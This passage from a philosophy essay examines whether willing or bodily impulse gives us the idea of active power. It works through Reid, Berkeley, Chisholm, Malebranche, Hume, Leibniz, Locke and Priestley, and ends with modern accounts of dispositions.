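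Resistance raises a further difficulty for anyone who wants to conclude from Biran's experience that bodies are inactive. If the man feels the door push back, he seems to be aware of the door acting as well as himself. Berkeley said that the disagreeable feeling of a weight pressing on us comes from motion it communicates to our nerves, so we do not feel any power in the weight. He may be right, but a critic can then say that the feeling of effort also comes from what is happening in our muscles, and that we do not feel any power in ourselves either.

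### From having the idea of power to having the power

Even if 4 is true and we understand pushes only by comparison with our own actions, that does not by itself show what billiard balls can or cannot do. A child may get her first idea of weight from the strain of carrying a bucket of water, but weight does not consist in anybody's exertion. The bucket is still heavy after she puts it down, and a boulder that nobody could lift is heavy too.

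Reid compares active power to pain. We get the idea of pain from our own pains, but it is the idea of something that a living being feels, so a stone could not be in pain. The disagreement over 5 is largely about whether active power is more like weight or more like pain. Where we got the idea does not settle this, because we got the ideas of weight, pain and active power all from our own case. Reid more or less concedes this. He says that experience can teach us what has happened but never what must be so, and that we therefore cannot learn from our own pains that only living things feel pain. By the same standard, we could not learn from our own actions that only things with wills have power.

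So Reid needs another argument for 5. He says that my relation to my action essentially involves my having conceived and willed it, since if I neither conceived nor willed something, I did not do it. My heartbeat and digestion are not my actions, because they do not depend on my will. If causing is my relation to my actions, then a thing with no will cannot cause anything. Reid also holds that a power to do something includes a power not to do it, which would by itself rule out the magnet and the falling stone.

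The example of the heart shows something about what counts as a person's own doing, but not that there is no other way of making something happen. If a man rolls over in his sleep and knocks a lamp off the table, he did not do it in Reid's sense. But the lamp fell for some reason, and his arm seems a good candidate for what made it fall. Reid would answer that the arm is a cause only in a loose sense, and would ask what "making" could mean in the strict sense without a will. This is a reasonable challenge, and perhaps nobody has an answer that would have satisfied him. Reid himself claimed only that it was "most probable" that lifeless things have no active power.

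Berkeley argues for 6 differently. Downing observes that the claim that all the known qualities of body are passive amounts to little more than saying that we sense no causal power in bodies, which would not show that they have none. On her reading, Berkeley argues in *De Motu* that we cannot even meaningfully suppose that they have any. He thinks a word can name something physical only if the senses or the imagination give us an idea of it, and they give us no idea of an active force in a body.

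Locke gives the obvious response, that we can take the idea of active power from our own minds and apply it to bodies. Berkeley rejects this because he thinks minds and bodies have nothing in common. Downing constructs a further argument for him from his attack on abstract ideas. A spirit's activity cannot exist apart from the spirit, and we cannot conceive separately what cannot exist separately, so we cannot separate the activity in thought and attribute it to a ball. Yet Berkeley also says that we can consider a figure merely as a triangle and ignore the sizes of its angles. It isn't clear why we can't likewise consider an act of will merely as something active and ignore the rest. Downing thinks Berkeley would have to require a more definite idea than this kind of attention can supply, and that he never defends this requirement.

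If Berkeley were right, 4 would need rewording. We could not understand a push even by comparing it with willing, since he forbids that comparison. We could understand only that one ball regularly moves after another has touched it, and that some spirit is responsible.

Reid also saw that having the idea of power does not show that we have power ourselves. Anatomists say that nerves act on muscles and muscles move the arm, but a man can raise his arm without thinking of either. Reid admits that we do not know how willing makes the muscle contract, or what happens in between. For all we know, he says, the willing may be only the occasion on which some other cause acts on the nerves. The French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche had held this view, usually called occasionalism, and took the other cause to be God. Reid thinks the same doubt arises about our power to direct our own thoughts, which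 was Berkeley's favourite example.

Reid adds that none of this affects moral responsibility. A man who deliberately shoots his neighbour dead is a murderer, although he only pulled the trigger and did not give the powder its force or the bullet its speed. But it does affect the claim that willing is the clearer case. Reid derives our idea of an efficient cause from a conviction that we are efficient causes, and he allows that, strictly speaking, the conviction may be false. A false conviction could still have given us the idea, but then we would have a clear idea of something we had never come across, in ourselves or anywhere else.

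The four philosophers therefore need different parts of the argument. Biran needs a strong form of 3, that we actually feel ourselves causing something. Reid needs only a conviction that we cause our movements, but he also needs 5 to deny power to lifeless things. In the *Principles*, Berkeley relies on a stronger version of 2, that there is nothing in bodies except what we perceive, and so doesn't need 5. Chisholm stops at 4, and his main point does not require even that.

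### What "the agent caused it" adds

In *Human Freedom and the Self*, Chisholm (1964) starts from moral responsibility. He argues that if a man is responsible for shooting someone, he could have refrained, so the shot cannot have been the inevitable result of events outside his control. Those events may include his own beliefs and desires. If a flood of desire made him fire, he was no more responsible than a badly built dam that breaks in a real flood. But if the shot had no cause at all, he was not responsible for it either. Chisholm concludes that something other than an event must have caused some event involved in the act, and he thinks this cause can only have been the man.

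Chisholm calls agent causation "immanent" causation, and the causing of one event by another "transeunt" causation. He illustrates both with Aristotle's example of a man who moves a stone with a staff. The motion of the hand causes the motion of the staff, which causes the motion of the stone. Muscles move the hand, and events in the brain cause the muscles to move. Chisholm accepts all of this, and claims only that somewhere in the series, presumably in the brain, there is an event that the man caused and that no other event caused.

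A natural objection is that the man moved his hand but did nothing to his brain, which he may not even know he has. Chisholm replies that we make many things happen without doing them in the ordinary sense. A man who picks up a staff also stirs the air, moves a shadow and frees some blades of grass, perhaps without knowing it. He could also make something happen in his brain without knowing it. The difference is that the brain event helps cause the staff to move, whereas the air stirs because the staff moves.

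Chisholm finds another objection harder. On his theory, the man did not cause the brain event, A, by first doing something else, such as performing an act of will, because that would be a further event needing its own cause. So no change in the man marks the difference between his causing A and A's simply happening, and A is the same event in either case. The difficulty is to explain what we add to "A happened" when we say "the agent caused A to happen".

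He answers that we add that A had a cause and that the man was the cause. To anyone who finds this answer empty, he puts the same question about events. What do we add to "B happened and then A happened" when we say that B caused A? It seems we can again answer only that B was the cause. He concludes that causation by events is no clearer than causation by agents, and that anyone who believes in causes faces this difficulty.

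This is a good reply to some opponents. A philosopher who holds that one event can make another happen, and that we cannot explain this "making" in other terms, cannot fairly object when Chisholm treats an agent's causing in the same way. But the reply doesn't show that we understand an agent's causing better than an event's, because the two can be equally obscure, as Locke thought moving a body by a push and moving it by thought were.

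Chisholm's argument also works less well against someone with a fuller account of event causation. With Salmon's lamp, we could interfere with the first thing to find out whether it produced the second or merely came before it. In the case of the man and the brain event, Chisholm says there is no earlier event to interfere with. He could reply that such experiments only help us detect causes and do not show what causing is. That is fair, but we still have a way to check claims about event causes and none for claims about agents.

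The English philosopher C. D. Broad had also raised a problem about timing some years before. The man exists both before and after A happens. If he is the cause, and no change in him is, it is hard to see why A happened when it did. Events happen at particular times, so event causation does not face this puzzle, or at least not in the same form.

Chisholm suggests that agent causation may be the clearer of the two, because "it is only by understanding our own causal efficacy" that we come to have the concept of cause. He relies on Reid's account of how children get the idea. Reid infers that lifeless things cause nothing, but Chisholm accepts that they can be causes, as when a flood breaks a dam.

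Chisholm's theory fits rather badly with the suggestion that our own experience makes agent causation clear. A man knows from the inside that he is raising his hand or picking up a staff. But what he causes as an agent, without any event causing it, is something in his brain that he knows nothing about. His experience is of the hand and the staff, and in Chisholm's own account events cause the movements of both. In a 1995 essay, Chisholm gave up part of the theory. He wrote that he had been wrong to think that causation by agents could not be reduced to causation by events, and he now counted it as one kind of event causation.

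## The view that neither case shows us any power

Chisholm defended agent causation by saying that causation by events is no easier to explain. Nicolas Malebranche and David Hume, who wrote much earlier, also treated willing and pushing alike, but drew conclusions less favorable to agent causation. Malebranche held that neither a rolling ball nor a human will has the power to move anything, and that only God moves things. Hume held that we never observe any power in a ball or in a will, and that we know no more about God's power.

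### What a true cause would have to be

Islamic theologians were the first to set out occasionalism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Occasionalism*, and it did not begin as a theory about minds and bodies. One of these theologians, al-Ghazālī (c. 1055–1111), argued that fire touching cotton and the cotton burning are two different things, so we can suppose that the first happens and the second doesn't without contradicting ourselves. In his view, they go together because God has decreed it, so God can keep the cotton from burning, which leaves room for miracles. Scholars disagree about whether he also denied that created things cause anything.

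Louis de La Forge, a French physician and follower of Descartes, applied occasionalism to this comparison in 1666, more than twenty years before Locke discussed it in his Essay. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that it is no harder to conceive how an unextended mind moves a body than how one body passes motion to another. He thought that both needed explaining. This counts against the old story, spread partly by Leibniz, that occasionalism was mainly a way to fix a problem in Descartes's account of mind and body.

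Malebranche, in *The Search for Truth* (1674–75), defines a true cause as one that the mind can perceive to be necessarily connected with its effect. He finds such a connection only in God, because an all-powerful being cannot, without contradiction, will something that then fails to happen, whereas a man can will his arm to move while it stays still. So the man's willing is only an "occasional" cause, the occasion on which God moves the arm. Malebranche says the same of a ball that strikes another.

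Malebranche considers whether God could give some of his power to a creature, such as an angel that moves a body. He thinks this could only mean that God wills the body to move whenever the angel wills it, in which case God's will, rather than the angel's, guarantees the movement. He also imagines God punishing demons by doing the opposite of what they will, so that a body goes right because they willed it to go left. We could still reliably predict the movement from what the demons willed, but nobody would say that God had given them his power.

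The example of the demons gives good reason to think that regularity isn't enough for power, but it doesn't show that power requires a connection as strict as logic. A man who turns on a tap fills the bath, even though the water company might have cut off the supply that morning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many theists accepted that God could always override a creature and still held that the creature does something when God lets it. Malebranche has to show that to cause something is to necessitate it, but his definition only assumes this.

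Ott (2008), in *Causation, Intentionality, and the Case for Occasionalism*, argues that the assumption was less odd than it looks now. Malebranche's scholastic opponents defined a power by what it produces. On their view, something that touched suitable paper, with God's cooperation, and did not burn it would not be fire. They already believed, then, in a strict tie between cause and effect. Malebranche kept the tie but adopted Descartes's idea of body, and nothing in a body's size, shape or motion refers to anything that comes later. On Ott's reading, a volition does refer to what comes later, because it is a volition *that* something happen. In a later dialogue, Malebranche asks which way an armchair would go, and how fast, if it could move itself, and replies that one would first have to make a man of it. He took willing as his model of causing, as Berkeley and Reid did after him, but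 thought that only God's will meets that standard.

### Whether an agent must know how

Malebranche has a further argument about the human will, from anatomy. To move an arm, he says, somebody has to send animal spirits through the right nerves into the right muscles. Yet people who have never heard of nerves move their arms, often more skilfully than anatomists do. A man knows what it would take to turn a tower upside down, even though he can't do it, but nobody knows what it takes to move a finger by means of animal spirits. Malebranche concludes that only God knows how to do it and only God does it.

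The Dutch philosopher Arnold Geulincx had already stated this as a general principle that if you do not know how a thing comes about, you are not the one who does it. He inferred that he was "a mere spectator of this machine", referring to his own body (quoted in New Advent, an online Catholic encyclopedia).

Scribano, in *Quod nescis quomodo fiat, id non facis*, traces the puzzle to the ancient physician Galen. He had dissected enough animals to know how complicated a small movement is, and counted more than three hundred muscles that obey the will. He marvelled that a little boy who hears the word "bread" can repeat it at once without knowing how to place his tongue. Galen considered whether each muscle might be a small animal that understands our orders, rejected this, and left the question open. Scribano observes that neither Galen nor Geulincx explains why a cause should need to know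 how its effect is produced. Geulincx thought this requirement self-evident, and even denied that the sun heats anything, since the sun has no such knowledge.

Few people will agree with him about the sun. The principle is more plausible when applied to people, since a person can hardly set out to do something of which he has no conception. But a man who raises his arm does have a conception of his arm going up. He lacks only a nerve-by-nerve description of it, and Malebranche would have to explain why that description is the one that matters. A burglar who guesses the right combination by luck has still opened the safe himself, even though he didn't know the combination.

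People move their fingers too reliably for it to be luck, but the way the body is built could explain this without anyone knowing the details. Descartes explained the movements of animals this way, and Scribano argues that the principle is therefore foreign to Descartes's physics.

Ott thinks the weak point in Malebranche's argument from anatomy is the assumption that an effective volition must include the first link in the chain that leads to its result. When a driver wills his car to start, an electrical impulse has to reach the starter, but he need not will the impulse or know about it. On Ott's account, Malebranche thinks otherwise only because he already believes that a cause must have its immediate effect as its content. If so, the argument from anatomy depends on Malebranche's definition of a true cause.

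The driver at least knows that he must turn the key. A man who raises his arm seems to do nothing comparable in order to raise it, and the American philosopher Arthur Danto offered a way of understanding this. We move a stone by pushing it, but we do not do everything by doing something else. Danto called the exceptions basic actions. In *Basic Action and Practical Knowledge*, Small gives a reason for believing in them, which is that planning can end in action only if there are some things we "can just do". *Do I Ever Directly Raise My Arm?* (1967) explains that to say I directly raise my arm is to reject the question of what I do in order to raise it.

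Malebranche's comparison with the tower depends on whether someone has to do something else first in order to raise his arm. Someone who wants to overturn a tower must do other things first, such as digging under it, and he may not know what they are. If he does nothing first in order to raise his arm, there is no first step for him to be ignorant of. His nerves and muscles have to work, but he doesn't have to operate them as a separate step.

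Philosophers disagree about which actions are basic. *Action and Aberration* notes that raising an arm is usually basic, but not when a woman lifts her left arm with her right. McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, holds that only trying is ever basic, and that the arm's movement is a consequence that also depends on the world. The reply to Malebranche works on either view, since both allow that there is something the agent just does.

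Even if a man can raise his arm without doing anything else first, this does not show that he has any power. An occasionalist can agree that he does nothing first and add that God does the rest. *Must There Be Basic Action?* raises an objection that might have appealed to the occasionalist Geulincx. If an action starts with something the agent just does, he seems to leave the rest to "another power" and at best watch it happen. The essay concludes that we have no good reason to believe in basic actions. Someone who already doubts that we move our bodies could instead take the objection to support that doubt.

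### Hume's search for the impression of power

In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, the seventh section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume uses many of the same facts without the principle about knowing how. He starts by claiming that every simple idea copies an impression, something we have felt through the senses or inwardly. He concludes that to find out what we mean by "power", we should look for the impression that the idea came from.

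Hume starts with bodies. When one billiard ball hits another, all we see is the second one moving. If we perceived a power in the first ball, he argues, we could tell what would happen without ever having seen a collision. But we can easily imagine both balls stopping, or the first one rolling back the way it came.

Hume then turns to the suggestion that we feel power when we move our limbs. We are conscious that the movement follows our willing, he says, but not of how the willing produces it. He gives three reasons:

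1. To perceive the will's power would be to know how soul and body are joined, and nothing in nature is more mysterious. If a secret wish could move mountains or control the planets, that would be no harder to understand.
2. We can move our tongues and fingers at will, but not our hearts or livers. If we felt a power in the one case and its absence in the other, we would know why the will's control stops where it does. In fact we only learn by experience that it does.
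3. Anatomists tell us that the will does not act on the limb directly. It first moves certain muscles, nerves and animal spirits, and perhaps something smaller still. So a man wills one event, and a different event that he knows nothing about happens first. But a power is a power to produce some effect, so he cannot feel the power if he does not know what it produces.

The first of these matters even to people who don't believe in immaterial souls, because a man who decides to lift a finger is no more aware of his brain than of his soul's link with his body. Physiologists have since traced the route from brain to muscle by dissection and experiment, not by paying attention to what willing feels like.

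The second argument is open to doubt. A man knows how to begin bending his finger, but it's hard to say what trying to stop his heart would be. So willing may feel different in the two cases, as it should if we are conscious of a power over the finger but not over the heart. Hume can answer that this difference in feeling doesn't explain why the will moves the finger and not the heart. That is true, but somebody might perceive a power without being able to explain it.

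Hume's third argument relies on the same facts as Malebranche's but draws a weaker conclusion. Malebranche infers that we don't move our arms, which requires the doubtful principle that a cause must know how it produces its effect. Hume infers only that we don't feel the power by which we move them, and the existence of basic actions does not refute that.

### The paralysed hand

Along with the second argument, Hume describes a man suddenly struck with palsy in a leg or an arm, who often tries at first to use it as usual. Hume says this man is as conscious of power over his limb as a healthy man is. But the palsied man has no such power, and consciousness never deceives, so Hume concludes that neither man is conscious of any power.

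Hume was not the first to use such a case. *Hume and the Metaphysics of Agency* (Wood 2014) collects several, including one from Geulincx about a man who goes to bed healthy, wakes with a paralysed arm and reaches for his shirt. Wood also quotes a letter from Locke to the Dutch theologian Philippus van Limborch, published in 1708. Locke grants that when a paralytic wills to move his hand, the willing has no result. But he denies that the willing is incomplete, since it is the same act as when the hand moved.

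This remark fits what Locke says about palsy in the Essay, but it undermines his preference for willing as the source of our idea of power. If the act of willing is complete even when the hand stays still, nothing a man experiences in that act brings the movement about. The healthy man differs only in that his hand goes up, and he discovers this by seeing and feeling it, much as he discovers that the second ball moves. Locke might answer that he was interested only in where a motion begins, but a man can notice no earlier cause of a motion without perceiving a power that produces it.

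Wood thinks Hume was chiefly arguing against writers such as Samuel Colliber and Charles Mayne, who held that we are conscious of the will's power even before we use it. Mayne admitted that if anyone could lose a power without noticing, nobody could have been conscious of having it. Hume's palsied man loses a power in this way. Wood isn't certain that Hume had read either writer, but a 1731 edition of William King's *Origin of Evil*, which Hume probably knew, quotes them both on this point.

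The case is less decisive against a more careful opponent. A traveller may be unable to tell a mirage from a lake, but it doesn't follow that nobody ever sees a lake. Likewise, perhaps the healthy man feels his power and the palsied man only seems to. Hume rules this out by claiming that consciousness never deceives, but his opponent can deny that. The opponent then has to say what the healthy man feels besides the trying that both men feel, and it is difficult to think of anything except the movement itself.

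### Thoughts and efforts

Hume thinks similar arguments apply to calling up an idea at will, which was Berkeley's favourite example of activity. To know this power, we would have to understand the soul, the idea and how the one can produce the other, which seems to involve making something out of nothing. We also control our passions much less well than our ideas, and we know this only from experience. Hume adds that we control our thoughts better in the morning than in the evening, and better when fasting than after a full meal. He suspects that a hidden mechanism is responsible, and we cannot know the power without knowing that mechanism.

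He does not describe a man who wills to think of something and fails, which would be the mental counterpart of the palsied hand. Wood suggests an example on his behalf: we sometimes try to think of a word and cannot.

In a footnote, Hume considers whether the feeling of effort, on which Maine de Biran later built his account, shows us power. He objects that we also attribute power to things that we suppose make no effort, such as God, lifeless matter, and our own minds when a thought or a movement comes easily. He also says that nobody could tell from the feeling alone what would follow it. A man who had never pushed anything could not work out from the strain in his arms that a cart would roll.

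Hume admits that felt effort contributes a great deal to the "vulgar, inaccurate idea" of power. In another note he says we tend to transfer such feelings to lifeless things and imagine that they feel something when they pass on motion. Reid says something similar about the wind and the sea. But Reid thinks people who talk this way are misapplying a genuine idea of active power, while Hume thinks felt effort never gave them an accurate idea of power.

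### Impulse and volition on a level

Hume says that "power" now seems to have no meaning, but he has one possible source of the idea left to examine. A man who sees two balls collide for the first time can say only that one event followed the other. After many collisions, he expects the second ball to move as soon as he sees the first approach it. He sees nothing new in the balls, but he now feels his mind pass by habit from one event to the other, and Hume thinks this feeling is the impression that gives us the idea of power. He therefore defines a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects like the first are followed by objects like the second.

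By Hume's definition, our willings cause our movements in exactly the same sense that one ball moves another. Malebranche's demons also cause bodies to go right, since bodies regularly go right when the demons will them to go left. Hume's causes are roughly what Malebranche called occasions, except that Hume does not make God the true cause behind them.

Hume has two objections to putting God back in. One is that the theory takes us so far beyond experience that we should distrust any argument for it, however logical. The other is that the occasionalists' reason for denying power to bodies is equally a reason for denying it to God. They say that we cannot understand how one ball moves another, but we do not understand how any mind moves a body either, even a supreme one. Hume asks whether it is harder to conceive that motion arises from impulse than that it arises from volition, and answers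 that we are profoundly ignorant in both cases. This is very nearly what Locke says in II.xxiii, without the preference for willing that Locke adds. (Hume also says that Locke took no notice of occasionalism, which is wrong, since he wrote replies to it.)

Malebranche could answer that God's will is a special case, because it cannot fail. But this follows from calling God all-powerful, and does not explain how his willing has its effects. Wood points out that Malebranche can say little more about what God's power is than that it is his will. Hume also argues that we get our idea of God by reflecting on our own minds, so we cannot find in God a power that we did not find in ourselves. Malebranche would have rejected this argument, because he did not think we know God in that way.

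### How much perceiving a power would require

Hume assumes throughout that anyone who perceived a power could be certain of its effect in advance. The philosopher Edward Craig, as Wood reports, objects that this condition is "gratuitously strong". We might have an impression of power whenever we exert ourselves and still not know how willing moves the body, just as people saw and tasted water long before they knew what it was made of.

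Wood replies that Hume was asking whether our whole understanding of causation could come from willing, and that a strong condition suits that question. Hume does not deny that we feel exertion or that we have good reason to call ourselves causes. Wood's reply explains why Hume set the condition, but it doesn't fully answer Craig. If a power is something that produces its effect unless prevented, a person who perceived one still could not predict the effect with certainty, since he might not know what stood in the way. So the fact that we perceive no necessary connection does not by itself show that we perceive no power.

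The case of the palsied man is a better argument for Hume because it doesn't depend on necessity. Someone who thinks a power can fail still has to identify something, other than success, that successful willing has and unsuccessful willing lacks.

Even if neither case shows us any power, we could conclude only that we do not perceive power. Hume generally claims no more than this, and calls the power by which we move our limbs "unknown and inconceivable". Reid agrees that we are not conscious of our own power but still believes we have it. Malebranche concludes that creatures have no power, but his argument depends on his definition of a true cause.

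### What Hume leaves of agency

Wood finds two claims in Hume's account of human action. The first is that willing and moving are separate, so we can will without moving. The second is that we cannot understand how willing produces movement. Critics have called both claims peculiar to Hume. R. F. Stalley thinks Hume's palsied man is "clearly fictitious". Thomas Keutner thinks Hume confused willing with wishing, and bases this partly on Hume's remark about a secret wish that moves mountains.

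Wood replies that both claims were commonplace. The physician Jean Fernel wrote in 1567 that when the nerves fail, no will can move the limbs. The example of a wish that moves mountains came from Joseph Glanvill, who used it in 1661 to show how hard the will's influence is to understand. Wood thinks Hume used it for the same purpose. Richard Bentley said in 1692, in a single sentence, that we cannot conceive how the soul gets a hold on the body and that we are perfectly certain the soul moves it.

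These precedents show that neither claim depends on Hume's theory of ideas, but they do not show that the claims are true. Wood says only that the separation of willing from moving has some merit. He admits that it would take considerable work to answer philosophers such as Elizabeth Anscombe, who deny that an action consists of a willing and then a movement. If they are right, raising an arm is one thing, not two, and Hume's comparison with a pair of billiard balls fails. But these philosophers still have to explain what the palsied man did when he tried to move his arm, since he certainly seems to have done something.

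On Wood's reading, Hume leaves our everyday belief in our own agency intact. Our limbs usually move when we will them to, and this is reason enough to call the will a cause, in the same reduced sense in which the first ball is a cause. Hume can also still distinguish an action from a mere movement. A man who deliberately strikes his friend first wills to do it, and blows of that kind regularly follow such willings. If he strikes his friend in a convulsion, he does so without first willing it. But Hume would not say that we observe a power at work in the deliberate blow and not in the convulsive one.

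## The view that bodies have active powers of their own

Hume's doubts concerned what we observe, so they leave open whether balls and magnets have powers we never see. The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued in *Essay in Dynamics* (1695) that they must, because physics cannot explain even a simple collision unless every body has a force of its own. If he was right, a struck ball is not merely passive, and Locke's conjecture that active power belongs to spirits and passive power to matter is hard to defend.

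### Why a struck ball might do more than receive a push

At 25, Leibniz had published a theory in which bodies were inert and indifferent to motion and rest. He later saw that the theory absurdly implied that a pea hitting a cannonball would carry it away without slowing down, because nothing in the cannonball would resist motion. He concluded that bodies contain force as well as size and shape.

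The pea example shows only that bodies resist change. Leibniz himself classed resistance as a passive force, and Locke could accept that bodies have it, because resisting a change is not the same as beginning one.

A better argument for an active force starts from the relativity of motion. A hand hurts as much when it strikes a hanging stone as when the stone strikes it at the same speed. The pain depends on how fast the two approach each other, so Leibniz thought there was no fact about which of them was the striker. He also imagined two inflated balls colliding. Whichever was moving beforehand, both flatten by the same amount and spring back into shape. He inferred that both are equally active, and that each flies off by its own elastic force, with nothing passing into it from the other.

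This counts against Locke's claim that a ball struck by a cue undergoes a "bare passion". To someone moving alongside the cue, the cue would seem to be at rest and the ball would seem to run into it. But this symmetry would also hold if both bodies were passive, so a lot depends on the elastic force, and here Leibniz seems to claim too much. If a squashed ball sprang back into shape alone in empty space, it would stay where it was. It moves off after a collision only because it pushes against another body, which pushes back. So each ball does seem to act, but on the other ball and not on itself.

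Leibniz also argued that a motion never exists as a whole, because its earlier parts are over before its later parts begin. He thought the only thing real at any moment is a state produced by a force striving for change. A flash photograph of a rolling ball may look just like one of a ball at rest, yet only the rolling ball will be somewhere else a moment later. It is natural to think that something in the rolling ball already makes the difference. A critic can reply that the balls differ only in where they were before and where they will be next.

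In *On Nature Itself* (1698), Leibniz argued against the occasionalists that a command God gave long ago can do nothing now unless it left something lasting in the things commanded. He thought it left a force in them. Malebranche's answer is that God wills each movement as it happens, so he needs no force in bodies to carry out his will. This dispute is about how God governs the world, and observing collisions is unlikely to settle it.

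### How much motion a ball gives away

Locke's case for the passivity of bodies relies on the claim that a ball loses as much motion as it gives. In *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a dialogue that goes through Locke's book section by section, Leibniz calls this claim an "erroneous opinion" that the followers of Descartes had made fashionable. They measured motion as a body's size times its speed, ignoring its direction.

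Suppose a 1 kg ball rolls at 3 metres per second into a 2 kg ball at rest, and both are perfectly elastic. The light ball bounces back at 1 metre per second and the heavy one moves forward at 2. On the Cartesian measure, the amounts of motion before and after are

1 × 3 = 3 and (1 × 1) + (2 × 2) = 5.

The light ball has lost two units and the heavy ball has gained four. This is an ordinary collision, though Locke had said that such increases would be even harder to understand than an equal exchange. Momentum, which counts backward motion as negative, stays the same, since −1 + 4 = 3.

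Leibniz preferred to measure force by what a body can do before it has used the force up. Galileo had shown that a pendulum weight with twice the speed rises four times as high. So Leibniz took force to be proportional to size multiplied by the square of speed, which gives 9 both before and after the collision above. (Physicists now take half of this quantity and call it kinetic energy.)

Leibniz supported this measure with an argument from perpetual motion. Let a two-pound weight fall one foot, and call the speed it gains one unit. On the Cartesian measure, a one-pound weight moving at two units of speed has the same force, so we should be able to substitute it for the first. But a one-pound weight launched upwards at that speed rises four feet. Raising one pound four feet takes twice the work that a two-pound weight does by falling one foot, so by repeating the exchange we could get unlimited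 work from nothing. Leibniz took it for granted that this is impossible.

None of this makes the moving ball a source of anything, since Leibniz accepts that it loses as much *force* as it gives. He uses a dilemma to argue that it acts. Either the same motion passes from one ball to the other, which he considers a fantasy, or new motion arises in the second ball, in which case the first ball is "truly active". But Malebranche would say that God produces the new motion, and Leibniz's own essay on dynamics suggests that the second ball produces it in itself, so the dilemma does not prove that the first ball acts. It still raises a problem for Locke, who can hardly say that the ball only passes its motion on if he agrees with More that a state cannot pass from one thing to another.

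### What Leibniz made of section 28

Leibniz was not surprised that Locke, in comparing impulse and thought, found the communication of motion obscure, since Locke seemed to imagine a state leaving one subject and entering another. He objected more strongly to what Locke said about thought, replying that we have neither an idea nor any experience of a thought producing motion.

Locke had treated the mind's power to move bodies as a plain fact of daily life. Leibniz thought that souls change neither the force nor the direction of bodies. In his theory of pre-established harmony, God made soul and body so that each follows its own course and the two always agree, as two good clocks agree without either driving the other. When a man decides to lift his arm, the arm goes up because of earlier states of his body.

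Leibniz nevertheless welcomed Locke's conjecture about spirits and matter, provided that "spirit" covers all entelechies. He used Aristotle's word "entelechy" for the basic active force in a substance, and thought every entelechy has perceptions of some kind, though most never think. He also granted that we get our clearest idea of active power from the mind, and that matter, strictly speaking, has only passive power.

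Leibniz holds that bodies are active because there is something like a mind in them. In his view a stone, like a herd, is not strictly a single substance, but it involves active substances. This removes Locke's division between thinking spirits and unthinking bodies, but keeps a division between an active principle and passive matter within each body. Anyone who cannot believe that there are mindlike things in a stone will want a different reason for thinking that bodies have active powers.

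### Gravity and the elephant

Locke had written that bodies operate by impulse "and nothing else", but Newton's *Principia* (1687) changed his mind. In his last reply to Bishop Stillingfleet, published in 1699, he said that he still could not conceive of any other way, but that it was "too bold a presumption" to limit God's power by his own narrow conceptions. He now thought gravitation showed that God had given bodies powers we could never derive from our idea of body. He promised to correct the passage, and the 1700 edition says only that impulse is the one way in which we can *conceive* bodies to operate.

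Locke did not make a matching change to his remark about resting bodies in II.xxiii.28. If Newton is right, two lead balls at rest in empty space would start moving towards each other, although neither had any motion to pass on. In 1798 Henry Cavendish published measurements of the tiny pull that large lead balls exert on small ones. If active power is the ability to begin a motion where there was none, a pair of lead balls seems to have it.

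Newton would not have drawn this conclusion. He told Richard Bentley in 1693 that it was absurd to think gravity was innate in matter, so that one body could act on another through a vacuum with nothing in between. He thought something else must cause gravity, and left his readers to decide whether that cause was material. Leibniz, who had put force into every body, denied that there were any forces of attraction. He explained even the solidity of a stone by the push of surrounding matter. So gravity counts strongly against Locke's claim about resting bodies only if the pull belongs to the bodies themselves.

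Locke used gravity as a precedent when he argued, against Stillingfleet's denial, that matter could think. He said that God gives motion to some parts of matter, makes others into rose bushes and peach trees, and gives others the sense and spontaneous motion of an elephant. Nobody objects, he said, that any of this goes beyond the essence of matter. He asked why we should then declare it impossible for God to go a step further and add thought and volition.

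One answer is that attraction only changes where bodies are, whereas a thought is not a change of place. The precedent is therefore weaker than Locke suggests. It shows that being unable to conceive how matter could have a power is a poor reason to deny that it has one, but it gives us no reason to believe that any matter thinks.

Locke's example of the elephant weakens the conjecture about spirits more than his suggestion that matter might think does. If God has given some matter spontaneous motion, then some matter already has the active power that section 28 suggested might be proper to spirits. Locke also asked Stillingfleet why God could give a power of self-motion to an immaterial substance but not to a solid one, since neither has the power until God gives it. Given these arguments, the conjecture could at most describe how God happens to have distributed active power, not what matter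 is capable of.

If "spirit" covers anything that thinks, finding that matter can think would not refute the conjecture, but finding that lead balls attract one another by a power of their own would.

### Matter made of powers

Joseph Priestley, the English chemist and dissenting minister, went much further in his *Disquisitions Relating to Matter and Spirit* (1777). He held that a body consists of powers of attraction and repulsion, and denied that matter is solid and inert. He argued that without attraction the parts of a body would not hold together, so it would have no shape or size, and that repulsion keeps other things out of the space it occupies. He also cited experiments suggesting that surfaces resist each other before they touch, so that what feels like solid contact is repulsion at a small distance. He took much of this from the Jesuit physicist Roger Boscovich.

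Priestley would answer Locke's question about the cement by saying that attraction holds bodies together and that there is no further cement. This ends the regress by making the power basic, but it leaves how the power operates as obscure as before. It also removes the passive matter that Locke wanted to contrast with spirit. If a ball's solidity is a power to repel other bodies, a ball cannot have only passive powers.

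Readers may feel that something must do the attracting and repelling. If a thing is only a power to move other things, and those are only powers to move further things, it is hard to see what any of them moves. Priestley could answer that we never had an idea of this extra something, as Locke admitted when he wrote about substance. I doubt this will satisfy everyone, but the complaint is at least as old as the notion of substance and applies to others besides Priestley.

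Priestley inferred that nothing in matter rules out thought, and that human beings need no immaterial soul. He also believed that every human choice follows necessarily from earlier causes. So he attributed active powers to matter in the everyday sense, but denied that anything in nature begins a change that earlier causes did not determine.

Some present-day philosophers also treat powers, or dispositions, as real features of things. Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum, in *Getting Causes from Powers* (2011), hold that causes work by exercising powers, and that a power tends towards its effect without guaranteeing it. Striking a match tends to light it, but a gust of wind may prevent the flame. If the striking had necessitated the flame, they argue, adding the wind could not have prevented it. Malebranche denied that creatures are causes on the ground that their effects can fail to follow,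 but on Mumford and Anjum's account we should expect this of a power.

They also think that powers usually work together. Sugar dissolves in tea because of what both the sugar and the water are like. The fire that melts Locke's gold would not melt a firebrick, so the gold must contribute something too, and it is not obvious why its contribution should count as the passive one.

A follower of Hume will say that calling sugar soluble means only that it would dissolve if someone put it in water, and that no power lies behind this. The Australian philosopher C. B. Martin gave a counterexample in which a wire that is not live is connected to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch it and instantly makes it live. A current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, but the wire is not live now, so being live is not simply a matter of what would happen on contact. The American philosopher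 David Lewis replied with a more complicated analysis, which requires the thing to keep whatever property makes it behave as it does. Martin's case defeats the simple version of the proposal but doesn't settle whether bodies have powers of their own.

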